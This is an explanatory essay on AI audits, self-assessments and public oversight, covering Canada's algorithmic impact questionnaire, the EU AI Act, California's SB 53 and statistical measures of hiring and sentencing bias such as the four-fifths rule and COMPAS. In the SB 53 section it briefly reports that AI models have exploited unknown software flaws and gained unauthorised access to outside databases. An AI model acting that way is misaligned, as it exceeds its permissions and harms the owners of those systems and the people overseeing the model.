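# AI audits, assessments and public oversight

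## What counts as an AI audit

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported finding. Companies commission audits of the software that screens their job applicants. Regulators inspect the algorithms behind online platforms, and researchers and journalists test commercial systems without asking permission. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) found 341 audit studies in academic computing venues between 2018 and 2022. Their count excludes work by law firms, consultancies, newspapers and government agencies.

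People in the field disagree about what "audit" covers. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper by four regulators in the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, uses the word for any assessment of an algorithmic system, whether the assessor reads governance policies or inspects the model. ForHumanity, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI, objects to this kind of loose usage in its *Taxonomy*. Financial audits follow long-established principles, whereas people talking casually about AI may call any close look at an algorithm's fairness an audit.

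The two usages of "audit" come from financial auditing and from field tests for discrimination. Financial auditors check a company's records against accounting rules. Government economists developed the field tests to detect racial bias in housing, as Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) note in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*. Two testers who differ clearly in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and the researchers compare how the landlord treats them. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, traces algorithm audits to a 2014 proposal by Christian Sandvig and colleagues to adapt such tests to software. A researcher from this tradition who reads "audit" in a statute thinks of a single targeted experiment, while an accountant reading the same statute thinks of a comprehensive check.

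### The parts of an audit

Every audit has a subject, a criterion, evidence, a finding, a report and a reader. A hiring tool shows how these parts fit together. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes how the vendor pymetrics has candidates play games based on neuroscience research. Pymetrics trains a statistical model on the game results of top performers in a role, and the model scores each candidate for fit.

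An auditor first has to decide what to audit. It might be the model that scores applicants for one role, the vendor's procedure for building and checking such models, or the employer's whole hiring process, in which a recruiter may overrule the score. *Audit Cards* (2025) makes a similar distinction between model, governance and application audits. A good result for the model does not apply to the whole hiring process, because a model that passes applicants from different groups at equal rates can still send them to a biased interview panel.

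The criterion is the rule, threshold or standard against which the auditor judges the subject. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of testing and certification, the auditor needs the criterion before starting work, to know what information to collect. For hiring in the United States, the usual criterion is the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. Enforcement agencies will generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. If a hiring model passes 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.80.

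The auditor can do that calculation without access to the model, using only records of who passed, by group. An auditor with black-box access, who can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs, could also test it with invented candidates. Finding out why women pass less often may require white-box access, the ability to inspect the model's internals. Sometimes the records do not exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" for the features of a system that make an audit possible, such as available data and traceable decisions. Employers have a reason to keep records, because under the American guideline agencies may infer adverse impact from the lack of data if an employer has kept none and a group is under-represented in the job.

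The audit in the example found that the women's impact ratio fell short of four-fifths on these records. This does not establish that the tool discriminates, still less that the employer broke the law. A ratio of 0.85 would also have been limited evidence, because it would not have shown how the tool treats candidates with disabilities or whether the games predict good work.

The auditor then has to report the findings to someone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that train the most capable models, and recommends that each report give its scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the conditions under which they hold. Directors might receive the full text and the public a redacted one. The intended reader shapes the whole audit. A report that tells an employer's lawyer how exposed the company is to a lawsuit may be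 useless to a rejected applicant who wants to know whether her score was fair.

pymetrics wrote its own software, audit-AI, to run checks of this kind on its models, and released it as open source. When a developer or deployer examines its own system or practices, it carries out a self-assessment. Christo Wilson and colleagues later examined pymetrics from outside, with the company's cooperation, and they too used the four-fifths rule, as Kun relates. Outsiders and vendor could apply the same criterion, then, and a reader would still have reason to weigh their answers differently.

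### Four approaches from 2020

*Examining the Black Box*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, produced with DataKind UK in 2020, sorted the field into four approaches, two under "algorithm audit" and two under "algorithmic impact assessment".

Bias audits developed from field tests. The auditor starts with a specific hypothesis, such as that a face-analysis service misclassifies darker-skinned women more often than other people, and tests it by comparing the system's inputs with its outputs. The system is usually already in use, and the auditor usually can't see its code. Academics and investigative journalists conduct most published bias audits. Because each audit tests a specific hypothesis, it can miss other biases. For example, a system that treats men and women alike may still discriminate on other grounds.

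A regulatory inspection is closer to what accountants mean by an audit. The inspector checks an entire system against laws or norms, and may interview developers, demand data about users or read code, as well as run bias tests. This requires either statutory powers or the company's cooperation. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute could point to few examples, mainly a draft framework from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

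An algorithmic risk assessment comes before deployment. The people who build or buy a system forecast whom it may harm and how, and propose ways to reduce the harm. This process is modelled on environmental impact assessment. An algorithmic impact evaluation comes after deployment and measures what changed for the affected population. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for child-welfare referrals in 2016, and Stanford researchers later compared outcomes before and after. They found moderately better accuracy in the cases staff chose to investigate, slightly worse accuracy in those they screened out, and no large or consistent differences by race. Other reviews of the tool reached conflicting conclusions.

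The division still works well as a first sorting of purposes, but it barely addresses criteria. Neither the Stanford study nor a risk assessment is an audit in the strict sense, because the study measured effects without a threshold that the county could pass or fail, and a risk assessment is a forecast. A bias study becomes an audit only if it specifies how large a disparity counts as a failure, and the Ada Lovelace Institute itself found few standard benchmarks for that. *Assessing the Assessment* (Sloane and Moss, 2023) treats audits and impact assessments as complementary practices that produce different forms of accountability. That seems right, because a forecast can prompt a redesign before anyone is harmed, and an audit can show that the redesign missed its target.

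### Evaluation, red teaming and certification

Work on general-purpose models has introduced more terms. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the broadest of them, covering both evaluation, which is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it, and verification, which is confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit can draw on both. For example, an auditor might measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, which is evaluation, and check a developer's statement that it trained the chatbot with a certain amount of computing power, which is verification.

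The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists audits as one kind of evaluation, alongside benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In *Audit Cards*, by contrast, an evaluation is a test that someone runs during an audit. This narrower use of "evaluation" is more helpful because a test score alone is not a verdict. A model that answers 70% of a set of virology questions correctly has neither passed nor failed until someone supplies a criterion.

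Red teaming is a deliberate search for flaws in which people, often outsiders, try to provoke a model into harmful or unexpected behaviour. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes this definition and says that OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Red teaming can show that a flaw exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there are none, because the result depends on the team's skill, the hours it spent and what it thought to try.

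Conformity assessment is a term from product safety. ISO/IEC define it as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, and they count testing, inspection and certification among its activities. A successful assessment leads to a statement of conformity, which is called a declaration when the provider issues it about its own product and a certification when a third party issues it. In accreditation, a third party attests that an assessor is competent and impartial. Brundage and colleagues explain how conformity assessment works for Europe's CE mark, the safety mark on toys and electronics. A manufacturer may generally declare conformity itself, based on its own tests and documentation, but for high-risk products an accredited outside assessor known as a notified body must review the design and perform tests.

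Some authors deliberately avoid the word "audit". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" instead for a combined review of process and technology, because "audit" sounds punitive and suggests that something has already gone wrong. But auditors also use "assurance" to mean the degree of confidence they state in a conclusion, given the evidence examined, and they grade it in levels. A reader may therefore expect a high degree of confidence from what is only a friendly review.

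### First, second and third parties

By convention, a first-party audit is a company's examination of its own products. A second-party audit comes from a customer or another contractual counterparty, such as a city that tests facial recognition software before buying it. A third-party audit comes from an ostensibly independent party engaged specifically to carry it out, typically under standards fixed in advance. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out this convention, which does not count uninvited work by journalists, academics and non-profits as audits, and warns that usage varies. In a wider sense, a third-party auditor is any auditor outside the audited organisation, whether the organisation hires it or it acts on its own initiative. Usage varies most in the most common case, where the developer pays a consultancy to do the audit.

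| Scheme | Consultancy that the developer hires | Regulator | Uninvited journalist or academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | First-party if the developer controls the work | Second-party where it protects consumers | Third-party if without a user interest |
| Raji and colleagues | Third-party, though perhaps not "external" | Third-party | External oversight, but not an audit by convention |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Second-party | Third-party | Third-party |
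| Birhane and colleagues | Internal | External | External |

So the same engagement can be first-, second- or third-party, depending on which definitions are used. Readers also can't tell from the label whether the auditor is independent. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and distinguish it from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An outside firm can lack either. Raji and colleagues use the 2018 human rights assessment of Facebook's presence in Myanmar as an example of third-party work, although Facebook had engaged the non-profit that carried it out. They also describe the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a hiring software firm whose control over publication led to conflicting accounts of the result.

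Birhane and colleagues accept an in-house examination as an audit if the examiners work apart from the engineers who built the system. That definition is defensible, but outsiders have little means of checking the separation. Public oversight is different because regulators, audit offices, legislatures and courts answer to the public and have no client. It also includes the disclosure that lets citizens and the press examine systems for themselves.

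### The same word in law

Lawmakers have adopted these terms without resolving their ambiguities. In Canada, a federal directive in force since April 2020 requires senior officials to carry out an "algorithmic impact assessment" of automated decision systems. In practice, they fill in an online questionnaire about their own project, and the answers set a risk level that brings further duties. Facebook's human rights impact assessment in Myanmar, by contrast, was a study by an outside organisation. "Conformity assessment" is also ambiguous. Hartmann and colleagues note that in the draft of the EU's AI Act, it can be internal or external.

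The term "audit" is also used inconsistently. The British regulator's draft auditing framework was meant to guide both the regulator's own inspections and companies' internal compliance checks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an "independent audit" at least once a year. The auditors must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Birhane and colleagues nevertheless class these auditors as internal because they work under contract to the platform.

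The ambiguity matters because people rely on the word. A legislator may vote for audits believing that an inspector will visit, but the law may only require the company to complete a form and keep it. The company can then truthfully advertise that it has complied. Even a real outside examination may provide less than the word "audit" suggests. The DRCF concluded that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can provide only advice, not assurance.

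Anyone told that a system has passed an audit therefore needs to know who examined what, against which criterion, with what access, and for whom. Raji and colleagues recount that the facial recognition company Clearview AI once advertised its product as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a methodology of the American Civil Liberties Union. The advertisement gave a score and a method but did not identify the examiner, the version of the product, or the access. Accuracy was also the wrong criterion for people who objected to Clearview collecting images of their faces without asking.

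## How organisations assess their own systems

A developer that assesses its own system has several advantages over an outside auditor. Its staff know which data they used and where they took shortcuts. They can start before anyone else knows the system exists, and they can change the design if they find a problem, whereas an outside auditor who arrives after launch can usually only report it.

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues for regulation that requires impact assessments. He argues that they are most useful when a project's effects on society are unknown and hard to measure, the builders have too little incentive to find out, and the public has no other way to find out. He thinks algorithmic systems fit that description. He says the requirement should make builders think about harm before changes become expensive, and should leave a record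 of their decisions and reasons that policymakers can learn from.

But if only the firm has the knowledge, the firm also decides how hard to look and how to describe what it finds, and the regulator depends on its cooperation. Selbst expects the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability to shape what firms write. For example, a firm that records a harm it foresaw may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. He therefore thinks the first aim will be hard to achieve in the short term. He is more hopeful about the second, because even incomplete records can inform policy, and firms may come to accept documentation as normal practice. He doubts that commercial outside assessors would solve the problem, since they would depend on the same firms for business.

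Selbst limits his argument to private firms. Canada's federal government does not operate for profit, but its self-assessments have some of the same weaknesses.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose May 2026 edition has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A project team answers the questions at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, and the department publishes the second set of answers.

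Most multiple-choice answers carry points. The risk answers can add up to 169 points: 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm, 8 for the type of decision, 52 for its impact and 55 for the data. The mitigation answers can add up to 77. A team that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%.

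Suppose a department builds a model that selects benefit claims for fraud investigation, and the department's answers add up to 90 risk points. That is 53% of 169, which puts the system at Level III. It stays there unless the department also has at least 62 mitigation points, which would cut the score by 15% to 76.5, or 45%, and move the system down to Level II.

These are the main duties at each level in the April 2023 text of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board has since amended:

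| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
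| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

For the fraud model, one mitigation point determines whether a person must make the final decision and whether the department's most senior official must approve the system.

Because of how the questions are weighted, the level also depends on much besides harm. A system with the worst possible answer to every question in the impact area, and no points anywhere else, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". A real system that harmful would almost certainly collect points elsewhere. Missing knowledge can also lower the level, because the Treasury Board tells teams to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for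 mitigation questions, since the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions a team that hasn't looked for a problem scores the same as one that looked and found nothing.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives one team's answers to an earlier version of the questionnaire. New information about an employment insurance claim can trigger a recalculation, and the department has generated about 300,000 of these a year since 2013. A machine-learning model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the cases where the model predicts no change. The team scored the model at 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, which put it at Level I.

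Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data. The team answered "little to no impact" to all five questions about harm (to rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment), for one point each. Its reasons were weak. It pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog under six questions, including those on rights and dignity. It used another paragraph, about freeing officers for claims that need attention, to explain both why the model won't affect anyone's health and why it won't damage an ecosystem. The team also stated that the system connects to other IT systems, but later said that it is closed and has no connections, an answer that earned a mitigation point.

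The team's answer on economic harm is better. The team says that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, and that at worst, someone owed a higher benefit ends up in the "no change" group. It gave no figure for how often this happens. Officers check a random sample of these claims and recalculate when a claimant inquires. But Level I doesn't require notice that a model is involved, so a claimant may have no reason to inquire.

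If the department used the 126-point scale in an earlier edition of the Treasury Board's tool, as seems likely, its 30 points came to 24%. Three more points would have put the model at Level II, which requires peer review. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer's first task is to check the team's answers against the evidence and confirm the level. The department selects the reviewer and has to screen for conflicts of interest, which include payment for the review. This is a real check on the score, but a team that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids it.

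The Treasury Board has since improved the questions. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) added a question about how badly the system would affect people if it wrongly included or overlooked them, which is the issue in the insurance case. Teams must also say whether the training data represents the people the department serves.

It is harder to establish how many systems should have an assessment but don't. The Globe and Mail found early on that departments had submitted only one, from the Treasury Board itself, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. CTV News reported in *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* that the public register held 18 assessments in April 2024. A government spokesperson replied that the directive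 covers only uses with a direct impact on individuals or businesses, and that many applications have none. This probably explains much of the gap between the number of systems and the number of assessments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined the 409 systems in a newer, broader federal AI register and found that departments use 86% of them internally. But a tool that only officials use can still affect whose claim gets attention, and the department itself decides whether its system falls under the directive.

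The Treasury Board's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set the goal of increasing and verifying compliance. It proposed that a senior official in each department confirm in writing, before launch, that the system meets the directive. This would make someone answerable for a bad assessment, but the department would still be confirming its own compliance.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

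The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to assess some of their AI systems themselves. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. A company that develops such a system must show that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the company does this through "internal control", without an outside assessor.

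A hiring-software vendor such as pymetrics would first verify that its quality management system complies with the Act. It would then examine its technical documentation and judge whether the product meets the requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Finally, it would check that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation. If satisfied, the vendor would sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years and give it to authorities on request, but it doesn't have to publish it.

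The main exception on the list is biometrics, such as remote facial recognition. A provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied either the European Commission's own specifications or harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. Otherwise a notified body must review the quality system and the documentation, and it can examine the training data and run its own tests. AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, goes through the procedures in those laws, which often involve a notified body as well.

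Oddly, under the EU AI Act, a lack of harmonised standards triggers outside review only for biometric systems. A vendor of hiring software may assess its own product whether or not a standard exists. Without one, the vendor must decide what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy and then judge whether its product meets it. The vendor may also conclude that its product isn't high-risk, for instance because the software performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as it documents its reasoning.

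Some organisations that use high-risk systems must carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. For example, a city council must do an assessment for a hiring tool that an ordinary private employer could use without one. In the assessment, the organisation describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national authority of the results but doesn't need its approval.

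None of this is compulsory yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). There is therefore no record of how well companies assess themselves under the Act. The Canadian insurance case suggests that some assessments will be poor, particularly those that nobody outside the company reads. Companies face fines that a Canadian department doesn't, but fines deter carelessness only if an authority is likely to read the assessments.

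### Safety frameworks and SB 53

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, have even more discretion because they write the rules they assess themselves against, which they set out in safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies typically apply these frameworks. An internal team first tests whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with building a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, and the team assesses whether they work and whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model.

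According to the Forum, outside assessors can confirm a company's internal work by rerunning tests or checking the reasoning, probe the model with their own methods, or lend expertise that the company lacks. The Forum insists that they complement internal teams and don't replace them, because the internal teams know the systems best. As an industry body, it has an interest in that conclusion, and its members decide when to call in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes. Yet its report also contains some of the best reasons for outside checks. The Forum says that replication often reveals subtle but important problems, including plain errors in how the company ran the original test and results that change with small changes in the wording of a prompt. If a model came out just below a threshold, such an error could change the decision to release it.

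California made part of this practice compulsory with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain, among other things:

- the thresholds the company uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
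- how it reduces those risks and judges whether its safeguards are adequate
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- how it responds to serious safety incidents, and who inside the company makes sure that staff follow the framework.

A large developer also publishes a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model, including the results and the extent of any outside involvement. It may redact trade secrets and security details. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

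SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds, but the company must state them and keep to them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to promise less, which is the kind of response to liability that Selbst predicted. The law limits this incentive somewhat by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

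SB 53 is weaker on checking whether companies keep their promises. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits, and the law firm ZwillGen lists these among the provisions that SB 53 left out. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

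Singer, Bateman and colleagues are more favourable to SB 53, which they call a critical first step in *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026. They borrow their title from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which laid the groundwork for the law. In their reading, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws, which is close to Selbst's second aim and doesn't require every company to do an excellent job.

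A year after the law passed, the Carnegie report still treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework has to be. The attorney general can't enforce a framework that lacks detail, because nobody can show that a company broke a vague promise. The report also calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models and to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. It notes that models have meanwhile exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

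ARI seems to have the stronger argument on verification. Incident reports and whistleblower protections may reveal a failure, but SB 53 doesn't require outside checks of a framework that appears to be working. Illinois's law, which Carnegie counts among those that SB 53 inspired, adds a requirement for outside audits.

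## Measuring discrimination from a system's outputs

An outsider can compare how a system treats different people without seeing its code or getting help from its developer. Collecting the outputs is often easier than analysing them. The auditor has to choose a measure of the difference between groups and decide how large a difference counts as discrimination, and either choice can reverse the finding.

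### How outsiders collect evidence

The oldest method is the matched application, in which a researcher sends real employers job applications that differ in one signal, usually the name, and counts the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two influential experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago and found that applicants with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than applicants with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer. A single pair of applications is weak evidence, because an employer may lose one or fill the job before reading it. Over thousands of pairs, such accidents affect both groups about equally, so the remaining gap is an effect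 of the name.

Auditors of online platforms often have no application to send, so they create test accounts instead. An auditor might set up two accounts that differ only in the user's stated sex, visit the same pages with both, and record which job advertisements appear. Platforms also respond to location, device and time of day, so the auditor should run the accounts side by side and include some identical pairs to see how much results vary even when the accounts are the same. New accounts lack a real user's years of history, so the platform may treat them differently.

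An auditor can avoid inventing people by scraping a website, which means using a program to collect what the site displays, such as the order in which a freelance marketplace ranks its workers. But if the marketplace leaves some workers out of its results altogether, the scraped data will omit them too, and the auditor can't calculate how often the site selects people from each group.

When a company sells its system as a service, an auditor can query the interface directly. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis services, used this method, as do most audits of language models. The method is inexpensive and gives the auditor full control over the inputs. But an employer's product may add its own instructions, filters and human reviewers to the same model, and the auditor's queries bypass all of them.

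Decision records are the best evidence of what happened to real people. Journalists can request them from public bodies, and plaintiffs can seek them in court. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. But records are harder to interpret than experiments, because real applicants differ in experience and qualifications as well as in race or sex.

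### The impact ratio and chance

Suppose a screening tool passes 20% of men and 15% of women. The women's impact ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, which is below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

How much the 0.75 is worth depends on the number of applicants. If there were 100 men and 100 women, the tool passed 20 men and 15 women. One more successful woman would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.80 and changed the verdict. An auditor can express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The usual method works on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

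√((1 − 0.15)/15 + (1 − 0.20)/20) ≈ 0.31

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives an interval from about 0.41 to 1.38. The data are therefore compatible both with a tool that passes women at less than half the men's rate and with one that favours women.

With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.62 to 0.91. It no longer includes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. But it still includes 0.80, so the auditor can't be confident that the true ratio fails the four-fifths rule. At these selection rates, the auditor would need roughly 9,000 people in each group to be confident of that.

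Significance tests, which assess whether chance could plausibly explain a gap, have the opposite weakness, because with thousands of applicants even minor differences become statistically significant. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the ratio for this reason. The federal guideline that contained the four-fifths rule addressed both problems. A smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was "significant in both statistical and practical terms", as quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. If the numbers were too small to be reliable, agencies could consider data from a longer period, or results from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

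The guideline was less strict about individual tools. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies would ask an employer to evaluate a single component of its selection process only in certain listed cases or unusual circumstances. They could therefore miss an algorithm that rejected too many women at the first stage if later stages evened out the overall result.

The four-fifths rule is losing its official status. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the rule and the Uniform Guidelines, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) confirms that the commission approved the rescission as a final rule. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references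 from federal hiring regulations* reports that the Justice Department had concluded in June that the guidelines conflict with Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The National Law Review wrote in July that the EEOC projected an effective date of January 2027 and did not expect the change to affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

Employers remain liable under Title VII for disparate impact, so a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group even if nobody intended to discriminate. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission no longer supplies the 0.80 threshold that employers could use as a rough guide to when the ratio between groups' selection rates was a concern. Auditors can still calculate the ratio, and New York City requires it in bias audits of hiring tools.

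### COMPAS and the choice of measure

An impact ratio compares how often different groups get a favourable result, but does not measure whether the results were correct. Other measures count mistakes, and those measures can conflict with each other. The best-known example is a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had reoffended within two years. Among defendants who had not reoffended, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who had reoffended, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk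 score meant the same thing for both groups, because similar proportions of Black and White defendants with such scores went on to reoffend.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data on 6,150 of these defendants and found that both sides had their numbers right. They were using different measures:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends.
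- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. Northpointe wanted this to be equal across groups.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated high-risk.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low-risk. ProPublica compared both error rates.

The four quantities are related by an identity:

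FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 3,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 1,500 people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags 70% of them, or 1,050. Since these are 60% of everyone it flags, it must also flag 700 of the 1,500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 47%. In the second group the base rate is 20%, so 600 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 420 of them and wrongly flags 280 of the other 2,400, a false positive rate of about 12%.

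A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, yet people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to get one in the first group as in the second. The tool's developer can't fix this by moving the threshold alone. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 12% while keeping PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. The conflict would disappear only if the tool never wrongly flagged anyone or the groups had equal base rates. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at a higher cutoff, which some critics preferred because they argued that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low.

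The dispute is therefore about which mistakes matter, and that depends on how a court uses the score. If a high score means a longer sentence or higher bail, false positives harm people who would not have reoffended, and ProPublica's comparison measures this harm while Northpointe's does not. If a high score brings extra support, a false positive may even be a benefit. To interpret a score, a judge needs it to mean the same for every defendant, which Northpointe's measure checks. For sentencing and bail, ProPublica seems to have chosen the more relevant measure. But its result doesn't show that Northpointe built the tool carelessly, because any imperfect tool with equal predictive value across groups would produce unequal error rates when base rates differ. The base rates may also be misleading if the police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in the other.

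Hiring auditors can rarely measure how often a system rejects applicants who would have done the job well, because employers never find out how rejected applicants would have performed. Auditors can calculate selection rates without this information, which is a large part of their appeal.

### Missing data and overlapping groups

Even a selection rate requires the auditor to know which group each applicant belongs to, and many applicants don't say. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women give their sex, and the tool passes 200 of the men and 150 of the women, for a ratio of 0.75. Another 200 applicants don't answer, and 60 of them pass. If all 200 are women, the true ratio is about 0.88. If all 200 are men, it is about 0.69. The auditor can report this range, but can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80 without making an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

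American regulators will soon have less demographic data too. On the day it voted against the four-fifths rule, the EEOC stopped requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports covered employees, not applicants, so nobody could have calculated a hiring tool's impact ratio from them, but investigators used them to decide which employers to examine. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, argues that the data encouraged some companies to discriminate against White people and men, and that the agency can still subpoena what it needs. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that erasing the data would make discrimination harder to prove. Her objection is serious because a subpoena helps only once investigators suspect a particular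 employer.

Auditors who have no record of people's sex or race sometimes infer it. They may guess sex from a first name, or estimate race from how common a surname is in each racial group and the racial makeup of the applicant's neighbourhood. Mistakes in these guesses tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. In the example of 20% and 15%, suppose the groups are the same size and the auditor misclassifies a random fifth of each group as belonging to the other. The measured rates become 19% and 16%, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, which passes. If the mistakes aren't random, for instance because the method works better for poorer neighbourhoods, the measured gap can be either too small or too large.

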